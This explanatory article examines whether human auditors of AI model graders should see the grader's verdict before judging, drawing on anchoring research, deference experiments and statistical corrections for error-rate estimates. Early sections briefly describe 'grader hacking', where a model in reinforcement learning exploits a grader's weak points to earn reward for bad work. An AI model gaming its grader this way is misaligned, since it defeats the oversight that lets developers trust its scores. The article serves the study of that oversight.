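# Showing or hiding the automated verdict from human auditors

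## What a human audit of an automated grader is for

A model grader is an AI model that judges another model's work. It receives the task, the work and usually a list of criteria or a reference answer, and it returns a verdict, which is either a score or a pass or fail. Developers use model graders because there is far more output than people can read, and because much of it, such as essays, medical answers and proposed changes to a program, has no answer key that ordinary software could check it against. Human auditors then check a sample of the verdicts. Whoever sets up the audit has to decide whether the auditors see the grader's verdict before they judge the work, only afterwards, or not at all.

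### From verdict to reward

Some verdicts are only reported in a benchmark table, while others are used directly in training. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, describe how this training works. A model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies become more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

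Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives an example from training a model that suggests edits inside a programmer's editor. In the first phase of training, the model produced eight candidate responses to each task. Where an edit was called for and the model offered one, a language model scored it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A score of 0.8 or more earned a reward of 1 if the edit also passed some rule-based checks, and anything lower earned 0. The update then made the rewarded candidates more likely and the others less likely. A bad edit that passed both the grader and the checks therefore earned the same reward as a good one.

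That is why one of Barber and Denain's interviewees insisted that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service that the company is now retiring, uses the term "grader hacking" for cases where a model learns to exploit a grader's weak points. Such a model scores highly with the model grader and poorly with human experts, a gap that can be seen only if human experts also grade its work.

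An automated grader can accept bad work (a false pass) or reject good work (a false fail). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one language-model grader that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. For code, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that false fails were often the more common error in tests of five models, and that more elaborate prompts made them worse.

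Researchers disagree about how much this matters for training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training still works when some rewards are wrong, but doesn't work out which errors lead to which outcomes. Gupta and Joshi think the effect depends on the kind of error: random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that the model can learn to trigger may stall or wreck training.

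A few false fails can also do lasting damage. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that one model answered correctly, but a strict grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions about former-state capitals it had previously known, none of which it had trained on. In a separate test with a more lenient grader, changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the problem. A small spot check would probably miss it too, because a random 50 of the 750 questions would include, on average, fewer than one of the twelve.

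### Three purposes

People audit graders for at least three reasons, and the reasons call for different things from the same auditor.

The first is estimation. Someone wants to know how often the grader is wrong, either to report the figure or to adjust other figures by it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the adjustment. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the grader passes a correct answer and *q*₀ the probability that it fails an incorrect one. If a share θ of the answers is really correct, the share that the grader passes is

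*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If a grader fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of incorrect ones, a model that is right half the time will appear to be right 60% of the time. The formula turns the 60% back into 50%. The two error rates come from items that both people and the grader have judged. The formula treats the human labels as the truth, so if those labels are biased towards the grader's verdicts, the corrected result will be too.

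*Edit Recommendation* (2026) contains a typical estimation audit. The paper tests whether language models can predict the next change a user will ask for, and it uses a model grader to decide whether each prediction matches the real request. A human annotator, who could not see the grader's results, judged 50 pairs that the grader had passed and 50 that it had failed, and agreed with it on 46 of the passes and 47 of the fails.

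Splitting the sample evenly between passes and fails is a sensible way to learn about both verdicts, but it affects the share of true matches that the grader appears to recognise. In this sample, the grader had passed 46 of the 49 pairs that the human called a match, or 94%. If it passes only a fifth of all pairs in ordinary use, the same findings imply that it recognises about 79% of true matches, because fails would then outnumber passes four to one and some of those fails would be false.

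An estimate of a grader's error rates also becomes outdated as the model it grades changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing them got stronger. They recommend measuring error rates on the trained model's own output at the start and end of training.

The second purpose is to find and correct wrong verdicts. An audit that estimates the error rate accurately but leaves the errors in place has failed at this. Random sampling is poorly suited to the task, since checking 5% of the verdicts will fix about 5% of the mistakes at best.

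*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used human audits for both purposes. Its grader decided whether a reported software flaw matched a known vulnerability. To estimate the grader's accuracy, two doctoral students in security labelled 50 random findings without seeing its decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the grader on 48. The researchers then checked every finding the grader had accepted and found one false pass. Both disagreements in the blind sample were false fails, which a check of only the accepted findings could not have found.

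The third purpose is tuning, which means using the corrections to change the grader. LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models, describes the most direct form in its documentation, *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*. The software inserts people's corrections into the grader's prompt as worked examples.

An audit meant for tuning a grader does not need to measure the grader's error rate. Microsoft's engineers read through their model's attempts and noticed that the main grader did not reliably flag one kind of badly placed insertion. Because that grader already had 14 criteria to apply, they built a second grader to check only for that fault. A few telling cases were enough, and they did not have to be representative.

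Mixing the purposes causes trouble, though, because labels used to tune a grader are poor evidence of how good it has become. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) studies an AI system that facilitates group discussions. The researchers' first grading rubric agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When they let the system learn from that grader, it acquired a rule that it must intervene every so many turns, which no annotator had endorsed. The researchers then collected judgments from 20 people on 50 moments in the discussions, studied where the grader and the people disagreed, and rewrote the rubric. Kappa rose to 0.70, but that figure seems to come from the same 50 moments that guided the rewriting, so it probably overstates how well the new rubric agrees with people.

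### Three sequences of screens

An auditor's software can show the verdict at different moments, which gives three basic designs.

| Design | First screen | What the auditor records | When the verdict appears | What the auditor may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Task, work, criteria | Own judgment | Never; someone compares the two afterwards | Nothing, once submitted |
| Verdict-shown review | Task, work, criteria and the grader's verdict | Confirmation, or a different verdict | From the start | The grader's verdict |
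| Judge-then-reveal review | Task, work, criteria | Own judgment, then a final one | On a second screen, after the first judgment | Own judgment; the first version stays on file |

A blind auditor can disagree with the grader without knowing it, while an auditor in verdict-shown review has to object deliberately. In LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores*, the reviewer clicks on the grader's score, opens an edit panel, types in the desired score and may add an explanation. There is no matching step for recording agreement, so the corrections alone don't show whether someone examined and accepted an unchanged score or never opened it. Judge-then-reveal review records two judgments from each auditor, one before the verdict appears and one after.

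The concern about showing auditors the verdict goes by two names, anchoring and automation bias. In anchoring, a value seen first pulls a later estimate toward it. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, including acceptance of its errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition that divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it. An auditor who overlooks a bug in a program that the grader has passed may be making either error, or both.

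Two audits can produce the same agreement rate but measure different things. In the code-auditing study, annotators who did not know the verdicts agreed with 48 out of 50, or 96%. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) took a random 20% of its graders' results, 272 items, and adjudicated each by hand "against the recorded automated verdict". It confirmed 261, also 96%. This second figure is the share of verdicts that a person found acceptable on inspection. It may well equal the share that the person would have reached alone, but the audit as described cannot establish that.

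### Dietz's two practices

Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, objects to both of the usual ways of involving people in automated evaluation. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes them as follows.

In verdict-shown review, the model proposes a verdict and a person corrects it where they disagree. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* objects that the person sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion, and cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues as evidence that people then go along with the machine even when it is wrong. The essay calls this the Rubber-Stamp Effect, a name from a catalogue of 14 failure modes by Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025). It also objects to using the corrections for tuning, because the bias gets into the signal that was supposed to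 remove it. For example, a false pass that the auditor accepts is fed back to the grader as a human-endorsed verdict.

In the other practice, blind review, people grade a set of examples without seeing any machine score, and developers use those grades to calibrate or evaluate the grader. Dietz grants that this removes anchoring, but she dislikes that it leaves people without support in the hard task of giving one number to a long response under a complicated rubric. The resulting label is difficult to produce and interpret, a failure the catalogue lists as Black-box Labeling. People tire and miss details. They also revise their standards as they grade, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift in 2024, so the last grades in a batch may not reflect the same standards as the first.

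How serious each of the two objections is depends on the audit. A second auditor or a larger sample will help if auditors make scattered mistakes, but adding auditors who look at the same screen won't help if their mistakes follow the grader's. Criteria drift falls somewhere in between, since it is not random. The difficulty of unaided grading also varies widely with the question. The two security students agreed on all 50 of their findings, whereas individual annotators in the group-discussion study matched one another only 47% of the time. Dietz's second objection therefore matters for tasks like the group-discussion one, and very little for tasks like the security one.

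Her own proposal changes the question that people answer. Experts list the information a good response must contain or avoid, and the model only checks whether each item is there. She presents this as a prototype and reports no experiment showing that it reduces anchoring.

### A running example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of each design. A grader has passed 1,000 coding solutions, of which 940 are correct and 60 are wrong. Human auditors then review these passes. When they work blind, they object to 80% of the wrong solutions (their catch rate) and 5% of the correct ones (their false alarm rate).

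In the example, 60 of the 1,000 solutions that the grader passed are wrong, so 6% of its passes are wrong. This differs from the grader's false positive rate, which is the share of all the wrong solutions it saw that it passed. If it saw 300 wrong solutions and failed 240 of them, its false positive rate would be 20%. The example also leaves out the solutions that the grader failed, so we can't use it to measure how often the grader fails correct solutions.

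The remaining quantity, the deference rate, depends on what the auditor sees. It is how often an auditor who would have objected to the automated verdict accepts it because it is visible. In blind review the rate is zero because the verdict is hidden.

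## How a visible verdict changes a reviewer's judgment

An auditor can accept a wrong verdict for several reasons. The displayed score may shift their own estimate of what the work deserves, or draw their attention to the parts that fit it. They may want to save effort, or they may think the grader is more likely to be right than they are. All of these can affect one decision, but it helps to separate them because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For instance, paying auditors for accuracy might make them check more carefully, but it wouldn't help much if the score had already changed what looked right to them.

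### Anchoring

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

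Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring happens because people start from the number they have seen, move away from it, and stop too soon. Later psychologists added that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose an essay deserves about 6 out of 10, and an auditor would find anything from 5 to 7 reasonable. The auditor may lower a grader's 9 to 7 and stop there, or raise a 3 to 5 and stop there. Either way, the auditor has changed the score by two points and may well feel that they used their own judgment. On this account, vague criteria make anchoring worse because they widen the range of scores that seem plausible.

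Hiding the verdict does not remove every anchor. Tversky and Kahneman also gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median guess was 512 when the list began with 1, and 2,250 when it began with 8, while the correct answer is 40,320. People apparently extrapolated from the first few steps. A blind auditor who reads a long answer from the top could similarly anchor on its opening, although the auditor would at least not be copying the grader's error.

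Anchoring is easy to produce, but its explanation is still in dispute. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if people adjust step by step away from an anchor, those with less time should end up closer to it. Their four experiments, with 898 participants in total, did not show this. In one, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or half the true figure. The high hints raised estimates by almost 1,600 km on average, and a two-minute limit made no significant difference. This test was weak because people with the time limit did not report feeling more hurried than those without it. Still, the four results together give little reason to think that telling auditors to take their time would prevent anchoring.

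In another of the four experiments, participants chose between two alternatives instead of giving a number, and the anchoring effect disappeared. An auditor who can only pass or fail the work makes the same kind of choice. Anchoring in the strict sense may therefore matter more for scores than for pass or fail decisions, though one laboratory task about counting letters is weak evidence for that. A grader's pass could still influence the auditor through the other routes because, unlike a number on a wheel, it comes from a grader that the auditor knows has processed the work.

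### Looking for what fits

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*, proposed a rival theory of anchoring in which comparing something with a value brings to mind facts that fit the value, and these facts are then the easiest to use when people make their own estimate. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) set this out as the selective accessibility model, in which people test whether the anchor is the right answer by looking for evidence that it is. Bahník and Strack's *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* cites an example in which people recognised words related to luxury cars more quickly after comparing car prices with a high figure.

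In an audit, someone who knows that an essay received 9 out of 10 would read it for strengths, while someone who knows that it received 3 would read it for faults. Both may list accurate observations, but the lists would support different scores.

The evidence is against the selective accessibility theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with a test that earlier researchers had treated as distinctive evidence of selective accessibility, and a fifth with a different method. None of them supported the theory, although anchoring itself was robust. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* reports a later experiment in which people compared a category with an anchor and then named an example from that category. Röseler and colleagues now regard the theory as falsified.

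These experiments tested whether a number alone brings matching facts to mind. A model grader often supplies facts too, in a written explanation. If the explanation for a pass is that the program handles empty input correctly, the auditor will probably check that and may spend less time on whatever the explanation leaves out. This could bias an audit even if selective accessibility doesn't explain why a number from a wheel of fortune affects people's estimates.

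### Checking someone else's work

Statistical offices faced a version of this problem long before model graders existed. One clerk codes survey answers, for example by turning a job description into an occupation number, and another clerk checks the codes. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, call the check "dependent" when the second clerk can see the first one's result, as in verdict-shown review. In their experiments, the checkers missed at least half of the coding errors. People who checked lists of housing units added only 81% of the missing units. According to the paper, independent checking finds more errors but costs more and has errors of its own.

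Lyberg and colleagues took four principles from social psychology that could explain the missed errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) applied these principles to people who check an AI's suggestions and found a way to test three of them.

| Principle | How it could mislead an auditor | Beck and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| People try to save mental effort | Accepting a verdict is less work than disputing it | Make some participants supply the right answer whenever they object |
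| People rely on rules of thumb | A few good verdicts at the start take the place of checking later ones | Make the first three suggestions all right or all wrong |
| Liking, similarity and trust can override reasoning | An auditor who is keen on AI gives the grader the benefit of the doubt | Measure attitudes to AI a week beforehand |
| People expect a system to be logical, not random | A strange verdict seems to have a reason that the auditor has missed | None, because the researchers could not observe this expectation |

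Auditors' expectation that a verdict has a logical basis may matter a good deal with model graders. An auditor who sees a strange verdict often can't tell whether the grader detected something subtle or made a mistake, and a fluent explanation makes the first easier to believe.

### An experiment with emissions tables

Beck and colleagues recruited their 2,784 participants, all US residents, through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand so that they could plant errors like those language models had made in earlier work on such reports.

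The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one condition from each of three pairs. Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while others only had to mark it. Some saw three correct figures at the start, and others saw three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus on top of the basic payment of £1.95 if they were among the most accurate tenth. Everyone then judged seven more tables, four of which had a wrong figure, and only these seven counted towards the results.

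The kind of error made the biggest difference to whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of misspelt values, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, for another year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions of what counted, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Catching these errors required understanding and applying a rule, while comparing two numbers was enough to catch a misspelt value.

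Deference alone does not explain the 31%. In another difficult table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required some knowledge of two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged that figure correctly, so most objected to a correct answer, whereas anyone who went along with the AI would have been right. Confusion seems to have affected judgments on hard items at least as much as deference did. Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly, while marking every figure as incorrect would have scored 57%.

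Having to type a correction made people object less often, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. Beck and colleagues (2026) stress the missed errors in their *Harvard Data Science Review* summary, but accuracy did not fall. It was 68% for participants who had to supply corrections and 66% for those who did not, and about the same in both groups after adjustment for differences between participants. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

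That can still hurt an audit whose purpose is to find errors. In the running example, the grader has passed 940 correct solutions and 60 wrong ones. Suppose a tedious correction form lowers the auditors' false alarm rate from 5% to 4% and their catch rate from 80% to 70%. They will make about nine fewer mistaken objections but miss six more wrong solutions, so their overall accuracy will rise slightly even though the audit finds fewer errors. LangChain's edit panel also makes disagreeing more work, because the reviewer has to type in a new score. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge whether each suggestion is right and another could correct the wrong ones.

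Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Among the 1,230 participants who completed the survey, those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else associated with scepticism may explain the difference, but the pattern remained after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably also view AI favourably, which is a problem when they check their own systems.

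The other two manipulations, a bonus and three wrong figures at the start, had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win to motivate anyone, or participants may already have been doing their best. The early errors did not make people more suspicious of later figures, but they could only have affected participants who noticed them, and the task was only ten tables long. Someone who audits the same grader for months has far more opportunity to learn where it fails, or to stop checking carefully.

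Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a right one. Their average time was also the same whether they judged correctly or not, so an audit manager could not have used a log of time per item to find the errors they missed.

### An experiment with teachers

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated trust in the source by changing only who had supposedly given a mark. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student exercise from their own field, with five answers and a list that labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10 from a first grader, described as either a colleague or an AI system.

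That mark, a 5, was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too generous. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

| Error in the displayed mark | Fair mark | Displayed mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
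|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 5 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too generous | 2 | 5 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

The study's headline figure is that harsh marks left a 22% larger gap when they carried the AI label. The two averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, and puts the difference at 0.30 points (22% of 1.39), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.50. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, adjustment should not change the estimate much, but here it raised the estimate by half. The effect is probably real, but it is less than a third of a point on a ten-point scale, and the exact percentage deserves less weight than it has received.

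For generous marks, the gap was slightly smaller with the AI label, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not show that the label had no effect. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.63 points to an increase of about 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks would also fit the data. The researchers also compared harsh and generous marks in a single model and found that the AI label's effect differed significantly between them, which is better evidence of an asymmetry than one significant and one non-significant result. But *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the public registration filed before the experiment, describes a comparison of the two labels among 600 teachers and does not mention comparing harsh and generous marks. Someone should repeat the experiment before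 anyone builds an audit around the asymmetry. The title of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is much broader than the result.

Teachers' views of the first grader's ability and responsibility may help explain why a harsh mark is more persuasive from an AI. After marking the work, the teachers rated the first grader's ability, fairness, sense of responsibility and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because the ratings came after the marking and may partly be a result of it.

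The explanation also fits poorly with another of the study's findings. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and generous marks, though the difference was smaller for harsh ones. On average, they were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade at all. They therefore seem unlikely to have deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent than a colleague. They may have thought a strict AI was more competent than a lenient one, but that alone would not explain why they corrected the strict AI less than an equally strict person.

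The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. Still, the result for technological confidence is consistent with Beck and colleagues' finding about people who like AI. A team that picks its most enthusiastic AI users as auditors may be choosing the people least likely to object.

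### The missing comparison

Everyone in the emissions experiment saw a suggested figure, and every teacher saw a suggested mark before giving the final mark. Neither experiment had a group that judged the same items without a suggestion, so we can't tell from either how much of the error came from showing the suggestion.

How much deference the 31% catch rate for errors against the definitions reflects depends on how many people would have caught those errors without a suggestion, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such baseline. If 80% would have caught them, then about 61% of those people deferred to the displayed figure, and hiding it would help a lot. If only 35% would have caught them, the deference rate would be about 11%. The main problem would then be that the definitions were hard, and the participants would have needed better training.

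The experiment with teachers leaves even the direction of the effect open, because no group marked the exercise without seeing a 5. Teachers changed a harsh 5 less when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. They may have deferred to the AI, or they may have been especially ready to overrule a colleague who had been unfair to a pupil. Without that comparison group, we can't tell which label led to marks closer to those teachers would have given on their own. The teachers did mark one exercise unaided at the start of the survey, but it was a different one, which the researchers used to measure how lenient each teacher was.

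In a hiring experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose between job applicants without suggestions. When they saw recommendations from a severely biased AI, their choices followed its picks around 90% of the time. The unaided group's choices make it very unlikely that participants already shared the AI's preferences, which the 90% figure alone could not rule out.

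A comparison with unaided judgment can also show that reviewers give a visible verdict too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. An auditor can keep a mistaken objection after seeing a correct verdict, or drop a sound one after seeing a wrong verdict. Some experiments can detect both errors because they record each person's judgment before and after the machine's answer appears, as Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did with 372 Danish doctors in *AI adoption by human experts*.

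### False fails and false passes

A mark that is too harsh is roughly a false fail, and one that is too generous is roughly a false pass. If auditors behave as the teachers did, those who see an AI grader's verdicts will be slow to overturn its false fails, and slower than they would be to overturn a human grader's.

False passes can also distort a reviewer's judgment. Teachers who saw a generous mark settled on marks about 1.9 points from the fair one, compared with about 1.5 points for those who saw a harsh mark. They corrected generous errors less fully whoever had supposedly made them, and the AI label made no detectable difference to those errors. Kindness may explain part of this gap, though an auditor has no similar reason to be kind to a program. Some teachers wrote that illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's family circumstances affect how they grade, and they might have given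 more than 2 out of 10 to a pupil with one right answer even if they had seen no mark.

An auditor can correct most of the error in an automated score and still leave the wrong pass or fail decision in place. In Microsoft's training run for GitHub Copilot, an edit needed a score of at least 0.8 to earn a reward. Suppose an auditor with the same threshold sees a score of 0.5 for an edit that deserves 0.8, and raises it to 0.7. The auditor has removed two-thirds of the error, but the edit still fails. Goulas and colleagues did not test scores close to a pass mark, and they list this as a question for later experiments.

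False passes are also likely to cause more trouble than false fails for a practical reason, whatever label the verdict carries. A grader that fails a piece of work usually names a fault, and the auditor can check whether it is there. When the grader passes bad work, the auditor has to find the fault unaided. Some of these faults will be as obvious as a misspelt number. But a program that runs smoothly and breaks one requirement of the task is more like the figures that broke the emissions definitions, and participants missed more than two-thirds of those.

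## What deference does to the measured error rate

The simplest figure an audit can report is the objection rate, which is the share of the grader's verdicts that auditors rejected. In a small model, four quantities determine it. Let *e* be the grader's true error rate, *c* and *f* the catch rate and false alarm rate of auditors who work blind, and *d* the deference rate. A share *e*·*c* of all verdicts are wrong and would draw an objection from a blind auditor. A share (1 − *e*)·*f* are right but would draw one anyway. If auditors who can see the verdict drop a share *d* of those objections, the objection rate is

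(1 − *d*)[*e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*].

In the running example, 60 of the 1,000 passes are wrong, so *e* is 6%, while *c* is 80% and *f* is 5%. Blind auditors object to 48 of the wrong solutions and 47 of the correct ones, a rate of 9.5%. If the same auditors see the pass verdicts and defer to them half the time, they object to 24 wrong solutions and, on average, 23.5 correct ones, a rate of 4.75%.

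Both figures miss the true rate of 6%. The blind rate is too high because the 47 false alarms far outnumber the 12 errors that auditors miss. The verdict-shown rate is too low because deference has removed real catches along with false alarms. It is closer to 6% only by luck. If auditors objected to only 1% of correct solutions, the blind rate would be closer, at 5.7% compared with 2.9% for the verdict-shown rate.

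A change in the objection rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose it falls from 9.5% to 6.5% between two audits. The grader's error rate may have dropped from 6% to 2%, or the grader may be no better and deference may have risen from zero to 32%.

### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

When auditors work blind, *d* is zero, and solving the equation for *e* gives

*e* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

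For the blind audit, this is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 6%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced it because the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. The algebra is the same as in the earlier correction of a grader's pass rate, but here it corrects for human mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) also applies the formula to human checkers of model answers.

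The trouble starts when someone measures *c* and *f* in blind conditions and then uses them to correct a verdict-shown audit.

| Deference rate | Wrong solutions caught, out of 60 | Objection rate | Estimate of *e* using the blind *c* and *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 43 | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 36 | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 24 | 4.75% | −0.3% |

A negative estimate of the error rate shows that something is wrong, because a true error rate cannot be below zero. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, treats such estimates as inconsistent with the error rates that the user assumed. Auditors who object to 5% of correct work should object to at least 5% of all work, give or take sampling error. But in this example the estimate turns negative only once deference exceeds about 47%. At 25%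 deference, it is less than half the true value but still looks plausible.

A larger sample won't correct the estimate, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 1,000 audited passes and 50% deference, the 95% interval runs from −2.1% to 1.4% if we treat *c* and *f* as known, which already excludes the true 6%.

The correction does work if *c* and *f* come from auditors who saw the same kind of screen. With 50% deference, those rates are 40% and 2.5%, and (0.0475 − 0.025) / (0.40 − 0.025) is again 6%. The estimate is less precise, though, because the formula divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and deference has halved that difference. The margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the blind audit.

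Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake with model graders in place of people. To save on human labels, developers may measure a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model. In Fiedler's simulations, when the grader was much better at judging one model than the other, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the reused rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In the running example, "correcting" the raw verdict-shown figure with blind rates also increases the error, from 1.25 points too low to 6.3 points too low.

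Researchers don't always have the labels to avoid this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a classifier's estimates of how often different peer reviewers' comments are similar. The labelled sample had no pairs where both reviewers were human, so the paper assumes that the classifier's error rates also apply to such pairs, and acknowledges that this is untested.

Even in a blind audit, the team has to measure *c* and *f* on items whose true status is known. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty this measurement adds. If the team in the running example measures the two rates on 100 wrong and 100 correct solutions, the margin of error grows from 2.4 to 5.9 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from the false alarm rate *f*, because 94% of the audited solutions are correct and a small error in *f* affects all of them. With 1,000 known correct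 solutions instead of 100, the margin would be about 3.0 points. A team that tests its auditors only with planted wrong solutions therefore doesn't measure *f*, the rate that matters more for estimation.

### Agreement without accuracy

Many teams skip the correction and report how well the grader agrees with people. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical way to assess an automated grader, and points out that the usual agreement statistics can't separate random noise from systematic bias. Deference adds another problem by directly raising agreement.

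Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes work:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A grader that passes everything always has a kappa of zero, so the running example needs some failed solutions. Suppose the grader also failed 300 solutions, of which 240 were wrong and 60 were correct, and that auditors have the same catch rate and false alarm rate on these as on the passes.

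| | Blind | 50% deference | 100% deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors agree with the grader | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Auditors' final labels that are correct | 93.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| Bad work that the grader appears to fail (truly 80%) | 71.6% | 85.0% | 100% |

In blind review, auditors agree with the grader on 1,145 of the 1,300 solutions (88.1%). Chance agreement is 63.0%, so kappa is (0.881 − 0.630) / (1 − 0.630), or 0.68. With 50% deference, half of the 155 disagreements disappear and kappa rises to 0.84, even though the grader is no better and the auditors' labels are slightly worse. Under complete deference, kappa is 1 because the labels are copies of the grader's verdicts.

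*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how large this effect can be on a subjective task. The researchers recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, two older language models. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers graded the models against the majority labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

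GPT-4's suggestions also changed the conclusions someone would draw about the conversations. Unaided majorities found 4 of 200 excerpts in which a person described basing vaccine decisions on data, while majorities who saw the suggestions found 19.

The experiment can't establish which set of labels was better. Unaided annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and some suggestions may have alerted annotators to themes they had overlooked. But the score of 0.79 still doesn't measure how well GPT-4 matches independent human judgment, which is how most readers would understand it.

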